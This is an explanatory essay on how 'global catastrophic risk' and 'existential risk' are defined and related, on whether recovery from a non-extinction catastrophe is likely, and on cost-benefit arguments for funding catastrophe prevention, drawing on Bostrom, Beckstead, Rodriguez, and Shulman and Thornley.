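Historians' estimates of deaths from the 1918 influenza range from about 20 million to 100 million, out of a world population of roughly 1.8 billion. The Second World War killed some 70 to 85 million out of 2.3 billion. Governments have reported about 7 million deaths from Covid-19, but the World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number, in 2020 and 2021 alone.

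| | 1918 influenza | Second World War | Covid-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world population killed | About 1 to 5.5% | About 3 to 4% | About 0.2% |
| 2008 volume | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open Philanthropy, 2014 | Probably not | Disputable | Probably not |
| Open Philanthropy's glossary | No | Doubtful | Yes, if exposure to the virus is enough |
| Global Priorities Project, 2016 | No | No, unless its impact was "comparable" | No |
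| US law | Probably | Yes | Arguable |
| California law | No | No | No |

Covid-19 qualifies as a global catastrophe under the 2008 volume on either its estimated excess deaths or its economic cost. Its 7 million reported deaths alone would put it in the undecided range, but the International Monetary Fund projected in early 2022 that the world would lose nearly $14 trillion of output by 2024.

The Second World War is the hardest case for the trajectory test. Living standards in much of the world rose faster in the decades after 1945 than ever before, which suggests the war did no lasting damage. But we can't yet tell, because the war also produced nuclear weapons. If they one day destroy civilisation, a historian could reasonably trace the change of trajectory back to the 1940s.

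Open Philanthropy's glossary gives the oddest results. Fewer than two billion people were alive in 1918, so no disaster that year could have endangered "billions". Covid-19 infected or exposed most of the people alive and killed a small fraction of them. If "endangers" means exposing people to some risk of death, Covid-19 qualifies most easily, though it was the mildest of the three disasters. If it means exposing them to a serious chance of death, none of the three qualifies. Open Philanthropy offered the phrase as a question for its staff to ask about grants, and it probably shouldn't be treated as a definition.

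None of the three meets California's definition, because no frontier model played a part in them, though each killed at least 100,000 times as many people as the definition requires.

Most of these definitions are of risks, so a hazard can qualify even when its past instances do not. The 1918 influenza killed at most about one person in twenty, but a strain twice as lethal could have killed one in ten. A HuffPost article on the 2016 report is consistent only if read charitably in this way. It opens with the 1918 pandemic as an example of a global catastrophe, and soon afterwards describes global catastrophic risks as events that might kill a tenth of the world's population.

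### Three ways to relate the two terms

Bostrom usually treats existential risks as the worst kind of global catastrophic risk. He explained this relation at the 2006 Singularity Summit, a conference about advanced AI, in a talk transcribed in IEET's *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (2007). His diagram, much like the one in the 2008 book, adds a "trans-generational" scope to his earlier grid, for harm that reaches future generations as well as the living. Global catastrophic risks fill the four boxes where the scope is global or trans-generational and the intensity is endurable or terminal, while existential risks fill only the box that is both trans-generational and terminal.

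Open Philanthropy's glossary also classifies existential risks as a subset of global catastrophic risks, as does Effective Altruism Concepts, an online guide to the movement's vocabulary. The guide's examples of global catastrophes that were not existential are the Plague of Justinian and the Black Death, which each killed roughly 15 per cent of the world's population without obviously derailing humanity's long-term potential.

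Bostrom's diagram shows existential risks as a subset of global catastrophic risks, but this relation can fail when a global catastrophe is defined by a minimum death toll. If people permanently froze technology at today's level and otherwise lived comfortably, Bostrom would call the result an existential catastrophe, but it would kill no one and so would fall short of a threshold of 10 million deaths or a tenth of humanity. The same is true if people freely stop having children until no one is left. These cases count as global catastrophes only under a looser phrase such as "comparable impact", or under Berger's trajectory test, which covers them directly. The most familiar existential catastrophes, such as extinction in a war or a plague, meet every threshold for a global catastrophe.

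Existential disasters are much rarer than other global catastrophes, at least among natural hazards. Berger cites a US National Research Council report that estimated the yearly chance of a "possible global catastrophe" from an asteroid at 1 in 700,000, about 140 times the chance of an impact like the one believed to have killed the dinosaurs (1 in 100 million).

The evidence for the two categories also differs. Berger argues that humanity can't have faced a high natural risk of extinction for most of its history. If the chance had been 10 per cent in every 10,000 years, the chance of surviving 30 such periods would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. He adds that this reasoning is suspect, because only a species that survived could make the calculation. Survivable disasters raise that problem less, since people lived through them and left records. But because people can survive such disasters,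 humanity's long survival is no evidence that they are rare.

A survivable catastrophe can also be a step on the way to extinction. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides the path to extinction into three phases: a disaster starts to cause damage, grows into a global catastrophe, and finally reaches everyone. People can intervene in each phase. A laboratory rule might prevent an outbreak, a quarantine might stop it from spreading worldwide, and a refuge might protect a few survivors if it spread anyway. On this account, a pandemic belongs to both categories until it stops or reaches everyone.

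Other people use the terms interchangeably, and Bostrom did so himself in the 2006 talk. He listed familiar disasters, including wars, influenza and smallpox, and said that global catastrophic risks were "a different kettle of fish altogether". He then went straight on to estimates of existential risk. Yet his own diagram had just placed some survivable disasters among the global catastrophic risks, and two years later he and Ćirković counted the Spanish flu and the smallpox epidemics as global catastrophes. He may have misspoken, but the confusion can make estimates misleading. He quoted Martin Rees's figure of 50 per cent for the next hundred years as an estimate of existential risk, whereas in *Our Final Century* Rees gave even odds that our present civilisation would survive the century. A civilisation can end without its people dying out, and its survivors might build another.

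A listener can also take "global catastrophic risk" to mean only the disasters that humanity would survive. This reading comes naturally to anyone who calls the worst cases "existential risks". Similarly, people say "fingers and thumbs" even though a thumb is a finger in most anatomy books.

If a foundation director says, "We should spend more on global catastrophic risks than on existential risks," the meaning depends on how the listener defines the terms. If existential risks are a subset of global catastrophic risks, the statement is close to a truism, because every dollar spent on the former is also spent on the latter. If "global catastrophic risk" covers only survivable disasters, it is a controversial proposal to put pandemics that kill millions ahead of extinction. If the terms are interchangeable, it makes no sense.

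Probability estimates have the same ambiguity. An expert might put global catastrophic risk this century at 5 per cent and existential risk at 2 per cent. If existential risks are a subset of global catastrophic risks, the chance of either is 5 per cent. If the 5 per cent covers only disasters that humanity would survive, and at most one event of either kind occurs this century, the chance is 7 per cent.

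## Whether only extinction matters for the far future

Some people who care mainly about the distant future think that a catastrophe matters to it only if the catastrophe ends in extinction. Their argument has two premises:

1. The value of the very long-run future outweighs all other moral considerations.
2. Humanity would eventually recover from any catastrophe short of extinction, and its long-run prospects would then be about as good as before.

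If both are true, preventing extinction is overwhelmingly more important than preventing a smaller catastrophe, even one that kills billions of people.

In *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks* (2015), Nick Beckstead, then a philosopher on the staff of Open Philanthropy, stated the argument in order to dispute it. He associated it with the Future of Humanity Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and some effective altruists. He called a chain of events that kills hundreds of millions of people, such as an extreme pandemic, a "level 1 event", and one that ends in human extinction a "level 2 event". People with a "level 2 focus" want to work almost exclusively on extinction. Beckstead preferred a "dual focus", working on both levels.

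### The case for a level 2 focus

The premise about the long-run future depends on how many people might live in it. Bostrom began by cautiously assuming that Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, which allows at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. Lowering the chance of an existential catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives in expectation. His estimates that include space settlement are vastly larger.

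The best-known illustration comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, he reasoned, so killing the last 1 per cent would also prevent almost all of the history that humanity might have had.

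That comparison assumes the surviving 1 per cent would rebuild. Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that people are adaptable and that enough of them could survive a nuclear war or a supervolcano to preserve the species, for example in bunkers stocked with food and medicine. Bostrom thought people would probably rebuild even after a complete collapse of global civilisation. He wrote that anyone who predicted a permanent collapse needed to explain why recovery would not occur.

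Bostrom's rule of thumb for altruists, which he called maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Maxipok does not by itself require a focus on level 2, because a collapse without recovery is also an existential catastrophe. Someone who follows it has reason to ignore level 1 events only if recovery from them is nearly certain.

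### Why recovery might fail

Beckstead accepted the premise about the long-run future, which he had defended in his dissertation, but disputed the premise about recovery. Although he thought recovery "significantly more likely than not", he wanted a reason to be confident of it, whereas Bostrom wanted a reason to expect a permanent collapse. Beckstead argued that because nobody knows what has kept civilisation advancing, nobody can be sure that it would start advancing again after a shock of unprecedented size.

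For most of history, income per person barely grew. Fast growth came only in the last few centuries, along with democracy, religious tolerance and the abolition of slavery. Beckstead asked historians whether this growth was bound to happen. David Christian thought a species able to pass so much knowledge between generations was almost certain to learn to use fossil fuels eventually, though he warned that many historians distrust claims of inevitability. Joel Mokyr thought industrialisation needed an unusual scientific culture that arose in Europe, in which people valued experiment, doubted authority and looked for useful inventions. A catastrophe that destroyed this culture could end technological progress if Mokyr is right, but would probably only delay it if Christian is right.

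Past disasters give little guidance. On the estimates Beckstead used, the Black Death killed between 17 and 45 per cent of the world's people, while the 1918 influenza and the two world wars each killed 5 per cent or less. The plague came before rapid progress began, so it could not have interrupted that progress. Colin Rust, a reader of the GiveWell blog, where Beckstead's post first appeared, pointed out that the Black Death seems to have helped the survivors in western Europe, because labour was scarce, wages rose and serfdom declined. Beckstead replied that the modern world may respond differently. That is fair, but it also means the plague is no evidence that a modern society would fail to recover.

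He also described particular ways in which a level 1 event might do permanent damage:

- A catastrophe might hit hardest the few places where most innovative science happens. Scientists pass much of their skill directly to students, so losing a generation of them could stall progress for decades or end it. During a long stall, people might use up the accessible fossil fuels before they found a replacement.
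- Open societies might lose power to authoritarian ones, and a culture hostile to tolerance and equality might spread across the world and last. Such a civilisation could settle the stars and still achieve little of what it might have.
- A weakened humanity might suffer a second disaster. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of researchers in a secret biological weapons programme during the Cold War. A more violent world with better technology could run a far more dangerous one.

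A level 1 event might also improve humanity's prospects. Survivors could treat it as a warning, or they could reach dangerous technologies later, when they are wiser. Beckstead doubted both. The 1918 influenza motivates people to prepare for pandemics, but it has done little to make them careful about nuclear weapons. He also thought good institutions mattered more than extra time, because it is hard to prepare for a technology decades before it arrives. He acknowledged that he had not fully explained why he thought the harmful effects would outweigh the helpful ones.

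Beckstead wrote about levels because people used both "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" in different ways, and because what counts as an existential risk depends on distant consequences that are hard to predict. An extreme pandemic is an existential risk if civilisation might never recover from it, and Beckstead wanted to discuss whether it would recover. An event's level depends only on how many people die, so two people who disagree about recovery can still agree on the level.

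### How small a chance of failure would matter

Beckstead gave no probabilities, but he guessed that for most hazards the total risk to humanity's future from level 1 events was in the same rough ballpark as the risk from level 2 events. The comparison is easy to write down. Let p₁ be the chance of a level 1 event that does not end in extinction, p₂ the chance of a level 2 event, and r the non-recovery probability, which is the chance that civilisation never regains its long-run prospects after a level 1 event. If failing to recover costs as much as extinction, the expected losses, as shares of the future's value, are:

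- from level 1 events: p₁ × r
- from level 2 events: p₂

Level 1 events and extinction threaten the future equally when r = p₂/p₁, where r is the expected long-term harm of a level 1 event as a fraction of the harm of extinction. Suppose that the chance of a level 1 event this century (p₁) is 10 per cent and the chance of extinction (p₂) is 0.1 per cent. The two threats are then equal if r is 1 per cent. If r is 5 per cent, level 1 events threaten the future five times as much as extinction does. Even if r is 0.2 per cent, they account for a sixth of the total danger, which is too much to ignore. Focusing strictly on level 2 therefore makes sense only if r is far below p₂/p₁.

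Parfit's ranking of the two wars is compatible with a focus on both extinction and smaller catastrophes. Suppose the war that kills 99 per cent of people destroys 5 per cent of the future in expectation. Killing everyone else then destroys the remaining 95 per cent, so the difference between the two wars is 19 times the difference between peace and the smaller war. But Parfit was comparing how bad the outcomes would be, and a donor also needs to know how likely they are. If the smaller war is a hundred times as likely, it is the greater danger.

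The formula can mislead if it uses a single value of r for every level 1 event. Disasters that kill 300 million people and disasters that kill 99 per cent of humanity are both level 1 events, but the smaller ones are presumably much more likely and much easier to recover from. Suppose that the 10 per cent chance of a level 1 event consists of a 9.9 per cent chance of a disaster that kills less than half of humanity, with an r of 0.1 per cent, and a 0.1 per cent chance of one that kills nearly everyone, with an r of 10 per cent. Each contributes about 0.01 per cent of expected loss. Together they contribute a fifth as much as extinction, because the average r is only about 0.2 per cent. Supporters of a dual focus therefore can't combine the high probability of the smaller disasters with the poor recovery prospects of the largest.

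### Evidence on survival and recovery

A collapse could lead to extinction fairly directly if the survivors were unable to feed themselves. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* (2020), Luisa Rodriguez examined three cases and thought this unlikely in all of them. In the first, half of humanity died and the infrastructure survived, and she expected some regions to keep their food, water and power systems running. In the second, 90 per cent of people died and a nuclear winter followed. In the third, 99.99 per cent died, leaving 800,000 survivors, and she still considered extinction "fairly unlikely". She estimated that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

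Rodriguez's main reason was that scattered groups would face different troubles at different times. Suppose that eight million survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000, and that each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that they all die out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 and the same 99 per cent chance for each, it is 45 per cent, though Rodriguez found it implausible that so large a group would be that likely to die out. Independence is an optimistic assumption, since a long nuclear winter would harm many groups at once. Still, Parfit's smaller war would leave 80 million survivors, a hundred times as many as in her third case.

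But these survivors might never rebuild an industrial society. Rodriguez (2022), in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?*, examined a pessimistic case in which they lost both industry and farming. Farming arose separately in several regions after the last ice age, so she expected it to return quickly if the climate was suitable. Industrialisation happened only once, and historians disagree about whether ancient Rome and Song-dynasty China came close to it or lacked something essential.

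With one example to go on, she guessed that industrialisation takes about 10,000 years on average after farming begins, or 90,000 if Britain was very lucky. She supposed that the survivors would industrialise 3 to 90 times faster because they would have books, scrap metal to melt and machines to copy.

Rodriguez next asked whether a natural disaster would kill everyone before the survivors re-industrialised. Her figures fit the formula r = T/(T + N), where r is the chance that extinction comes first, T is the average time to re-industrialise and N is the average time until a natural extinction. If T is 10,000 years and N is 14,000, r is 10/24, or 42 per cent. The table converts her odds of recovery into chances of failure.

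| Time to re-industrialise | Natural extinction risk of 1 in 14,000 a year | Natural extinction risk of 1 in 870,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| As long as the first time, about 300,000 years | 95.5% | 26% |
| Farming returns quickly, industry takes as long as before | 42% | 1% |
| Best guess, 100 to 3,700 years | 1 to 19% | 0.01 to 0.4% |
| Pessimistic guess, 1,000 to 33,000 years | 7 to 68% | 0.1 to 3% |

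Her headline odds of recovery, 97 to 99.99 per cent, are based on the lower of the two extinction risks, which is the more reasonable choice. Both are upper limits that Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall estimated in a 2019 paper from how long humans have already survived. The 1 in 14,000 figure is based only on the record of our own species, and the true risk is almost certainly lower. The 1 in 870,000 figure is based on the much longer record of the whole genus *Homo*. With the lower risk, r after a total collapse is between 0.01 and 3 per cent, a range that includes the 1 per cent break-even figure from the earlier example. For level 1 events in general, r would be smaller, because many of them would not cause a total collapse. If one in ten did, even a 3 per cent chance of failure after collapse would give an r of only 0.3 per cent.

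But these figures cover only natural extinction, so they leave out much of what worried Beckstead, including a second, human-made disaster and a recovery under permanent tyranny. The short recovery times also depend on surviving institutions and values. Rodriguez thought these might speed recovery 5 to 10 times, compared with 1.1 to 2 times for books, but she called this view "very speculative". Her calculation partly assumes that Beckstead was wrong to fear that a catastrophe would destroy good institutions.

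Rodriguez wrote the study in 2019 and 2020, and when she published it in 2022 she warned that parts were likely to be substantially wrong. By then she thought stagnation was somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme warming could make farming harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures might not return to present levels for hundreds of thousands of years.

Florian Jehn, who writes a running review of research on societal collapse, later estimated a recovery time longer than Rodriguez's best guess but within her pessimistic range. *How long until recovery after collapse?* (Jehn 2024), which draws partly on archaeological data, allows about 2,000 years for foragers to become settled farmers, 2,500 for farming societies to become complex states and 500 for those states to industrialise. The total is roughly 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. At the lower extinction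 risk, Rodriguez's formula gives an r of about 0.6 per cent for a 5,000-year recovery.

Jehn's estimate assumes that the climate is favourable and that each step happens. He thought a return to pre-industrial society was likely if the collapse left the Earth in reasonable condition, but called re-industrialisation "quite uncertain". People have already burned much of the easily mined coal, although the metal in ruined cities would be easier to use than ore.

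Other writers in the far-future cause are more hopeful. Ord argued in *The Precipice* that people would probably re-establish civilisation, since isolated peoples had developed it independently at least seven times. MacAskill reached a similar conclusion in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), even for a catastrophe that killed 99 per cent of people, though he worried about the loss of accessible coal. Among his examples was Hiroshima, which regained its pre-war population within about a decade of the atomic bombing. But Hiroshima could draw on the rest of Japan, whereas after a global collapse no undamaged country could send engineers and food.

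### Danger during and after the recovery

The chance of eventual recovery matters less if the recovery itself is dangerous. Effective altruists debated this in replies to a 2023 forum post. *Mildly against the Longtermism --> GCR shift* argues that 99 and 100 per cent deaths differ hugely "if humanity recovers in the former case". One reader replied that the argument depended heavily on that "if". Another asked why a few thousand survivors of a virus would not rebuild, and suggested that they would face less danger than we do, with no climate crisis, little ability to maintain nuclear weapons and little prospect of building advanced AI. A third answered that survivors would remain vulnerable for a very long time, so the relevant figure is the total risk over that period, not the risk in any one year.

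Recovery could also mean going through the present dangers twice. Suppose that any civilisation faces Ord's estimated existential risk of 1 in 6 between inventing weapons that could destroy it and learning to control them. If ours collapsed after running half of that risk, its successors would face that half again. This would add about 8 percentage points to the chance of losing the future, even if people were certain to rebuild, which is eight times the break-even figure of 1 per cent.

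The result is sensitive to its assumptions. If most of the danger lies in technology that nobody has yet invented, we may have run only a tenth of the risk so far, and repeating that tenth would add about 1.7 points. If only one level 1 event in ten caused a collapse, the two figures would fall to 0.8 and 0.17. If the successors learned from our ruins, they might also get through the dangerous period more safely than we would have.

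A catastrophe can increase later risk without causing a collapse. Ord calls anything that does so an existential "risk factor", and his leading example is war between great powers. Rust's historical example is the First World War, which killed far fewer people than a level 1 event would but arguably caused or worsened both the 1918 pandemic and the Second World War.

Even a society that regained its technology after a collapse and avoided further disasters might have worse long-term prospects than before. In a chapter of *How Worlds Collapse*, an academic volume on past and possible future collapses, the existential risk researcher Haydn Belfield considered an unrecoverable collapse unlikely, though impossible to rule out. He thought it more important to ask which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world.

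How much this matters depends on how widely possible futures differ in value. MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue in *Beyond existential risk* that maxipok would justify an exclusive focus on existential risk only if likely futures were nearly all either extremely good or comparatively worthless. One could defend that assumption by claiming that any surviving society would very likely converge on a near-best form. MacAskill and Assadi reject the assumption, arguing that values, institutions and the distribution of power could become locked in during this century, and that people can influence which ones do. On their view, a society that rebuilt its factories under a worse political order might permanently lose, say, a fifth of the value it could have had, which is too small a loss to count as an existential catastrophe. But if one level 1 event in twenty led to such a loss, the expected loss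 would be 1 per cent, the same as for an r of 1 per cent.

The political order after a collapse might be better, though. In August 2025 Jehn reviewed a history of collapse by Luke Kemp, a critic of Bostrom's definition, that looks at how both ordinary people and the rich fared. If collapses sometimes free people from oppressive rulers, their average effect on later politics could be close to zero, or even good. Nobody has a reliable way to estimate this average for a global collapse, which would be the first of its kind.

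### What follows for the choice of hazards

Beckstead and the people he was answering agreed that the long-run future matters most. They also largely agreed that for most hazards a level 1 event is much more likely than extinction. The dispute is therefore about recovery, especially whether a recovered civilisation would have prospects as good as ours. If we count only the risk of natural extinction, r for a typical level 1 event is probably below 1 per cent. The case for a dual focus depends more on second disasters and worse institutions, for which we have only rough guesses. These guesses do not show that level 1 events are as great a threat as extinction, but where a level 1 event is a hundred times as likely as extinction, a strict level 2 focus requires more confidence in recovery than the evidence supports.

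Some hazards deserve a far-future donor's attention only under a dual focus on extinction and lesser catastrophes. Beckstead saw essentially no risk of extinction from a geomagnetic storm and an exceedingly low risk from a natural pandemic. Engineered pandemics are a priority even for a donor who focuses only on extinction, because somebody might design one to kill everyone, although Beckstead thought a level 1 engineered pandemic much more likely. He thought advanced AI might be an exception, with extinction about as likely as a lesser catastrophe. The break-even r would then be close to 100 per cent.

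Within nuclear policy, a level 2 focus favours preventing a war between the United States and Russia, the most likely cause of a severe nuclear winter. Climate scientists estimated in 2022 that a war between India and Pakistan could starve more than two billion people. Bostrom did not consider such a war an existential risk, but a donor with a dual focus has a reason to help prevent it.

The comparison so far concerns total risk, but a donor also needs to know what the next dollar would achieve. In a comment on Beckstead's post, Carl Shulman agreed that the two levels often threaten the future to a similar degree. But he argued that governments and researchers don't give extinction extra priority in proportion to its long-run importance, so some cheap ways of reducing it may remain. Beckstead replied that engineered pandemics and geoengineering received very little attention at either level.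 He thought Shulman's point was strongest for shelters that would help humanity recover from an otherwise fatal disaster, but his own earlier research had found limited scope for more work on them. Shulman accepted that neglect was only one of several factors.

A foundation choosing between masks and a sealed refuge could buy the masks for the sake of distant generations, because a pandemic that kills half of humanity might also damage the institutions those generations would depend on. Whether the masks are the better purchase depends on their price and on how much each option reduces the risk.

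## Defending the cause without the far future

Beckstead and his opponents both wanted to protect distant generations. But someone who gives those generations no weight can still want to prevent a catastrophe, because it might kill most of the people now alive. Several writers have argued that this reason alone justifies most of the work longtermists support. If they are right, a donor can support the cause without any opinion about population ethics or the far future.

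### Counting only people now alive

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a disaster in the next few decades kills all 8 billion people. The expected number of deaths is 80 million. A project that lowered the chance by a thousandth, from 1 per cent to 0.999 per cent, would save 80,000 lives in expectation. In recent years GiveWell has estimated that its top charities save a life for roughly $3,000 to $5,500. At $5,000 a life, those charities would need $400 million to save as many people, so the project is worth up to $400 million.

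| Disaster | Chance | Expected deaths | Lives saved by cutting the chance by a thousandth | Budget at $5,000 a life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 1% | 80 million | 80,000 | $400 million |
| A tenth of humanity dies | 1% | 8 million | 8,000 | $40 million |
| Everyone dies | 0.01% | 800,000 | 800 | $4 million |
| A tenth of humanity dies | 0.01% | 80,000 | 80 | $400,000 |

These budgets are a little too high. A small child saved from malaria gains perhaps 60 years of life, while the average person alive today has about 45 left, so counting years instead of lives would cut the budgets by about a quarter.

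The same project is worth far more to a longtermist. On Bostrom's cautious figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, lowering the chance of extinction from 1 per cent to 0.999 per cent would save an expected 100 billion lives. At $5,000 a life, that would justify spending $500 trillion, or about five years of the world's output. If the original risk were only 0.01 per cent, the same proportional reduction would still justify $5 trillion. A longtermist therefore hardly needs to know which risk estimate is right, but for someone who counts only present people, the estimate determines whether a $100 million project is worth funding.

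If only present people count, extinction also loses its special importance. The last tenth of humanity matters as much as any other tenth, so preventing a disaster that kills 800 million people deserves more money than preventing extinction if the disaster is more than ten times as likely and equally easy to prevent. The argument fits the label "global catastrophic risk" better than "existential risk", although the people who made it popular in 2022 were defending the latter.

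### What governments should pay

Richard Posner, an American federal judge, made an early version of the case in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. According to Parson's 2007 review, *The Big One*, Posner examined asteroid strikes, a runaway reaction in a particle accelerator, climate change and bioterrorism, and used cost-benefit analysis to argue that all four deserved more attention. The magazine Reason reported a talk in which he put the cost of an attack that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion, counting $7 million for each life and $300 trillion for pain and suffering. The government was then spending $2 billion a year on research to prevent such an attack. By Posner's estimate, that spending would be worthwhile even if it removed only a 1 in 500,000 yearly chance of the attack.

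Posner also priced human extinction, at $600 trillion. A hostile review in Mises Daily, a libertarian publication, called this perhaps the greatest unintentional reductio ad absurdum of his school of economics. The figure is also odd because it is lower than his price for 100 million American deaths. Spread over the 6.4 billion people alive in 2004, it comes to about $94,000 each, against $10 million for each American. He may have deliberately chosen a low figure to show that precautions were worthwhile even then. The price a writer puts on a life can change the answer a hundredfold, even if the estimate of the risk stays the same.

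Baum (2015), in *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity*, thought the far-future argument was sound but doubted that it moves many people. He cited a study in which people discounted lives saved a hundred years from now at 8 per cent a year, a rate at which one life saved today counts as much as about 2,200 saved then. Baum therefore went through the known hazards and asked which precautions people might take for other reasons. Almost every hazard could strike soon, apart from a few such as the slow warming of the Sun. Many precautions also bring unrelated benefits, which he called co-benefits. For example, energy-efficient buildings save money, and a better public health system helps in pandemics of every size.

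He found some precautions that perhaps only the far future could justify, such as permanently blockading island countries against disease, drilling around supervolcanoes to draw off their heat, and giving up whole technologies. He thought these were rarely the best place to start, and that people could probably remove most of the total risk without them.

*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a 2024 working paper by Shulman and Thornley, makes the case for the United States in much more detail. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and use Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, their combined probability is about 17 per cent for the century and 1.85 per cent for a decade. On these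 estimates, an average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Ord's 10 per cent estimate for AI does not quite fit Shulman and Thornley's definition. They treat it as a risk of at least 5 billion deaths, whereas Ord was estimating the risk of existential catastrophe, which could include a takeover that left most people alive but powerless.

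They propose a ten-year programme that would cost less than $400 billion. About $300 billion of the $320 billion they itemise is for biosecurity, including prototype vaccines, better protective equipment and a network to search waste water for new pathogens. They allow up to $10 billion each for AI and nuclear weapons. They assume that the programme lowers the decade's risk by 0.1 percentage points, and value that as follows:

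- A catastrophe kills at least 5 in 9 people, so 0.1 points off the risk saves 181,500 of 330 million Americans in expectation.
- The Department of Transportation's lowest "value of a statistical life" is $7 million. Agencies work out such values from what people pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their risk of death. At that price the lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the government pays everything now and the benefit comes in ten years, discounting at 7 per cent a year reduces this to $646 billion.

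Americans alive today would receive about 80 per cent of the benefit, or $517 billion, so the programme passes the test even if future people are given no weight. Shulman and Thornley consider 0.5 points a better estimate of the reduction than 0.1.

The result depends heavily on how much the programme reduces the risk of catastrophe. The paper argues that in a large set of imagined worlds matching everything we know about ours, the programme would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000. This is a judgement, with no model behind it that sceptical readers could check. On the most cautious assumptions, the programme stops paying for itself if it reduces the risk by less than about 0.06 percentage points.

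The pandemic measures have firmer support. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad occur about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance of one from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the proposed measures cost.

The programme is harder to justify for a private donor than for a government. Cutting the risk of 5 billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points saves 5 million people worldwide, so the $400 billion programme costs about $80,000 per life saved. That is 16 times the $5,000 a donor could pay to save a life through a health charity. If the cut were 0.5 points, the programme would cost $16,000 per life, still more than three times the charity's cost. Cheaper parts of the programme might do better. If the $10 billion for AI lowered the risk by 0.1 points on its own, it would save lives at $2,000 each. A donor can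 also pay for advocacy that persuades a government to spend its own money, which is roughly what Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to do.

They do not think the present generation's interests justify every measure against catastrophe. Refuges, their main example of a "pure longtermist good", would save few of the people now alive. They propose that governments fund refuges only as far as citizens are willing to pay for the sake of the future, and calculate that $5 from each American would raise $1.65 billion a year. The foundation choosing between masks and a refuge would therefore buy the masks on ordinary cost-benefit grounds, but would buy the refuge only if it had some concern for later generations.

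Shulman and Thornley argue that little would be lost by stopping there, partly because precautions overlap. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10 per cent chance that it destroys humanity's prospects. The total risk is 1 per cent. Safer laboratories might halve the first chance, and early detection the second. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point of risk, but whichever is added second removes only a quarter of a point. A longtermist government would spend far more than an ordinary one, but much of the extra money would go on reducing risks that other measures had already reduced. This is plausible for pandemics but less clear for refuges, which are meant for cases in which every other measure has failed.

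### The 2022 debate over the pitch

Effective altruists took up the argument because it offered an easier way to recruit people. Carl Shulman had already made it on a podcast in 2021. Nanda (2022) argued in *Simplify EA Pitches to “Holy Shit, X-Risk”* that two claims were enough to justify most of what the movement recommended: that AI has at least a 1 per cent chance of causing human extinction in his lifetime, and biological risks at least a 0.1 per cent chance. Nanda worked on AI safety, had just joined the AI company Anthropic, and did not consider himself a longtermist. He thought discussing future generations in introductory courses only gave newcomers another reason to disagree.

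Nanda's two thresholds lead to quite different conclusions if only present people count. A 1 per cent chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, equal to more than 130 years of malaria deaths at the present rate. A 0.1 per cent chance means 8 million, or about 13 years of malaria deaths. Someone convinced only of the 0.1 per cent biological claim would have reason to take the risk seriously, but to rank it above malaria she would also need to believe that her money could reduce it unusually cheaply.

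The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander made the same case two months later, without realising at first how closely he was following Nanda. *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (Alexander, 2022) cited a forecast of a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50 per cent chance by 2052. Alexander saw no need to begin with people in the year 30,000 if AI might kill "you and everyone you know". He thought philosophers should give their real reasons, but with everyone else he preferred to talk about existential risk.

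Alexander also doubted that longtermists and thoughtful "short-termists" often disagree in practice. To make them disagree, he had to invent a choice between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and removing a 1 per cent chance of a war that kills 10 billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, the options are equally good for people now alive, and only concern for the future makes preventing the war more important. He did not think real donors face such choices. A one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth about 7,000 lives, which health charities could then save for $30 million, but he expected $30 million to buy a much larger reduction in risk. Most of his argument depends on that expectation, and he gave no evidence for it.

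The journalist Matthew Yglesias reached a similar view in Slow Boring's *What's long-term about “longtermism”?*. He imagined someone studying bed nets who discovered a malaria parasite that was likely to wipe out humanity within decades. She would need to convince people that the parasite was real, but nobody would ask about her moral philosophy. Yglesias thought AI was similar because the controversial claim was how likely a catastrophe was.

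The forecaster Eli Lifland had tested this line of argument and concluded that existential risk becomes the top priority only if future people count. Yglesias replied that ranking causes is often beside the point. He wrote five columns a week and had little new to say about AI, so he could support work on it and still give 10 per cent of his subscription revenue to global health. He had never seen anyone claim that another $75 million would let them carry out a plan that would probably prevent extinction. That is a good answer for a columnist, but a foundation with a fixed budget has to rank its causes, so Lifland's point still applies to it.

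### Means and ends

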